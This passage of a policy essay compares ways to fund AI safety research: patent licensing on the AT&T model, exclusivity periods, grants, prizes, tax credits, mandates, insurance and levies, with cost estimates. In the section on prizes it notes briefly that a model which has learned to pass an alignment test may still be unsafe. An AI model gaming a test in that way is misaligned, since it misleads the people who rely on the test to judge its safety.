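AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, provides evidence for both sides. In the mid-1950s it controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities. Its research arm, Bell Labs, employed 6,000 people in 1950 and produced the transistor and the solar cell as well as better telephones. More than half of its patents were mainly useful in other industries. A company afraid of losing its customers the next year might not have paid for such research.

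The Bell System was protected from rivals, but regulators also let it charge customers enough to cover its approved costs and earn a set return, so it could recover its research spending and had less to gain by cutting it. An AI developer with an exclusive right but no such regulation could keep any money it didn't spend on research.

In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and to stay out of other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on these patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies, and found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues, the increase was 17% over the first five years. It was 32% among start-ups and individual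 inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. AT&T's own work building on these patents declined, but by less than other companies' work grew, probably because regulation protected AT&T's income.

Free patents did little for competition in telephone equipment, because Bell's local companies still refused to connect telephones that Bell's own factory hadn't made. (Griffith and Van Reenen mistakenly attribute the rise in innovation to the break-up of AT&T, which came in 1984.) Similarly, a newcomer to AI with free use of every safety method would still need chips and customers. But sharing safety methods is meant to make existing models safer, and free licences could be enough for that. A government that protected a developer's models could require the developer to license its safety findings for free in return.

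### The price of a safety dollar

If protected developers spend 5% of their extra profit on safety, buyers pay $20 for each dollar of safety work. A government grant costs taxpayers about $1.30, assuming that each dollar of tax wastes 30 cents by discouraging work and investment. (American budget guidance from 1992 used 25 cents.)

This comparison is a little unfair to exclusivity, because the other $19 goes to the developer and isn't wasted. A fairer test compares how much each method wastes. The table uses the patent example's figure of 10 cents of lost value per dollar of profit.

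| Share of extra profit spent on safety | Buyers pay per safety dollar | Value wasted per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $10 |
| 5% | $20 | $2 |
| 25% | $4 | 40 cents |
| 50% | $2 | 20 cents |
| 77% | $1.30 | 13 cents |
| *Grant, for comparison* | *$1.30, from taxpayers* | *30 cents* |

Exclusivity wastes less than a grant if developers spend more than a third of the extra profit on safety, but it costs the people who pay for it less than a grant does only if that share exceeds 77%. Anthropic spent an estimated 2% of its revenue on computing for safety in the first half of 2026. If it spent the same share of the extra profit this way, buyers would pay $50 for each dollar spent on safety.

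The rule on testing drugs in children shows what a strict condition can achieve. Michael Sinha and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, after paying for its trials, the median company earned 6.8 times their cost from the additional six months of exclusivity. Buyers therefore paid about $7.80 for each dollar of testing, as if companies had spent 13% of the extra profit on it. That share is much better than 5%, but the testing still cost six times as much as it would have through a grant.

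In theory, a regulator could set the condition high enough to match a grant. In the earlier break-even example, a developer earned $400 million a month during its lead and $100 million a month afterwards, so six months of exclusivity would be worth $1.8 billion. To match a grant, the regulator would have to require about $1.4 billion of additional safety work, roughly twice what Anthropic seems to spend on safety computing in a year. The developer would still gain $400 million. But the regulator would need to know the value of the exclusivity in advance, and the developer would have an incentive to understate it.

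Grants can also cost more than $1.30 per additional dollar of safety spending if they replace money that developers would have spent anyway. If every grant dollar displaced 40 cents of that money, the cost would rise to $2.17. Even then, exclusivity would be cheaper for buyers only if developers spent at least 46% of the extra profit on additional safety work.

### Grants and prizes

Grants are the best way to pay for research that has no customers yet, and the government can require recipients to publish their results. The main limitation is that grants are small. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on controlling advanced AI, about as much as Anthropic seems to spend on safety computing in ten days. Many outside researchers also need access to frontier models, which money alone won't get them.

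Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money for new AI companies would achieve much, because private investors already fund such companies heavily. This objection doesn't apply to freely available safety research, which attracts few investors.

A prize pays only for success, which suits problems with a clear test. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In August 2025 it awarded the winning team $4 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems. A prize for alignment would be harder to judge, because a model that has learned to pass the test may still be unsafe. Teams also need other funding to compete, because prize money arrives only after the work is done.

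### Tax credits

The *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a 25% tax credit for safety and security research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risks as its models become more capable. The credit would expire after ten years. The publishing requirement is a major advantage over an exclusivity period because other developers could use the research immediately.

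In the earlier square-root model, a developer that receives 30% of the benefit of safety research does 9% of the research that would be best for society. A 25% credit would raise that to 16%, and a 70% credit would raise it to the optimum.

The effect also depends on whether the credit covers all safety spending or only the increase, which ARI leaves open. If it covers everything, a company that raises its safety spending from $720 million to $721 million gets about $180 million for $1 million of additional work. If it covers only the increase, a company that spends another $100 million gets $25 million this year but raises next year's baseline, so it loses the same amount of credit a year later. A fixed baseline would avoid both problems.

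Relabelling would be a problem here too, because ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, which customers already pay for. A company that makes a loss owes little tax, so it would get little immediate benefit unless the government paid the credit in cash.

### Mandates and insurance

A mandate makes all developers pay for safety work directly. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion a year for a company of Anthropic's present size. Mandates work best for tasks that officials can describe and check, such as a test before release, and are poorly suited to open-ended research.

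*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) suggests how a mandate could also pay for new methods. Governments would set goals and require developers to buy oversight from private companies that had shown they could meet those goals. The companies would have a reason to invest in better oversight tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, OpenAI's own safety team leaves to become such a company. As with New York's emissions testers, the government would have to keep checking results in case companies won business by being lenient.

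Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial interest in safety. An insurer that covers several developers gains from research that makes all their models safer, so it captures some of the benefit that a single developer would miss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that an insurance mandate could help fund research for this reason. But according to the paper, insurers are unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, and public grants remain essential.

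American nuclear operators already share risk in this way. Each buys $500 million of insurance per site, and after a serious accident at any plant, all of them would contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up a joint institute to inspect one another's plants. Insurers may be reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from the policies they sell to companies.

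### Joint research, windfall promises and levies

Developers can already fund safety research jointly, with some protection from antitrust law. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, some of it from charities. Anthropic is estimated to spend about that much on computing for safety work every five days in 2026. The developers know which problems matter, but nobody can make them contribute.

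Developers could also promise to share very large profits through a windfall clause. In a 2020 illustration by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, payments begin when annual profits exceed 0.1% of world output, or about $110 billion today. The payments could be enormous, but they would probably arrive too late to fund safety work on the models that generated the profits, and they might never arrive. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four competing AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue but only $100 billion in profit. World output in that scenario is $672 trillion, which would put the threshold at $672 billion, so none of the companies would owe anything.

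Such promises are also hard to enforce if the company can renegotiate them. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A levy on revenue would raise money sooner and more reliably than an exclusivity period. Since April 2025, Britain has charged gambling companies between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets, to fund research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. The levy replaced a system in which companies chose how much to donate. A 1% levy on frontier developers would raise about $680 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter revenue rate. If 5% of the extra profit from exclusivity went to safety, raising the same amount would require buyers to pay the company another $13.6 billion a year, equal to a fifth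 of its revenue.

Developers could pay a levy even under competition, because if they all owe the same levy, each can add it to its prices without losing customers to the others. Even with the very thin margins in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, a levy of 0.1% would raise $10 billion a year from each company. The levy would also have to cover foreign developers' sales in the country, or those developers would gain a small advantage. It would collect almost nothing from developers that give away their model weights, though it could apply to companies that host those models.

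An independent body could spend the money on grants, so managers under pressure to release the next model wouldn't decide how much safety research to do. That body would need staff who understand frontier AI, and developers would try to influence what it funded. Parliament or Congress could also divert the money, as the United States has done with nuclear waste fees. Nuclear operators paid these fees for three decades, and the government still hasn't opened a permanent store for their spent fuel.
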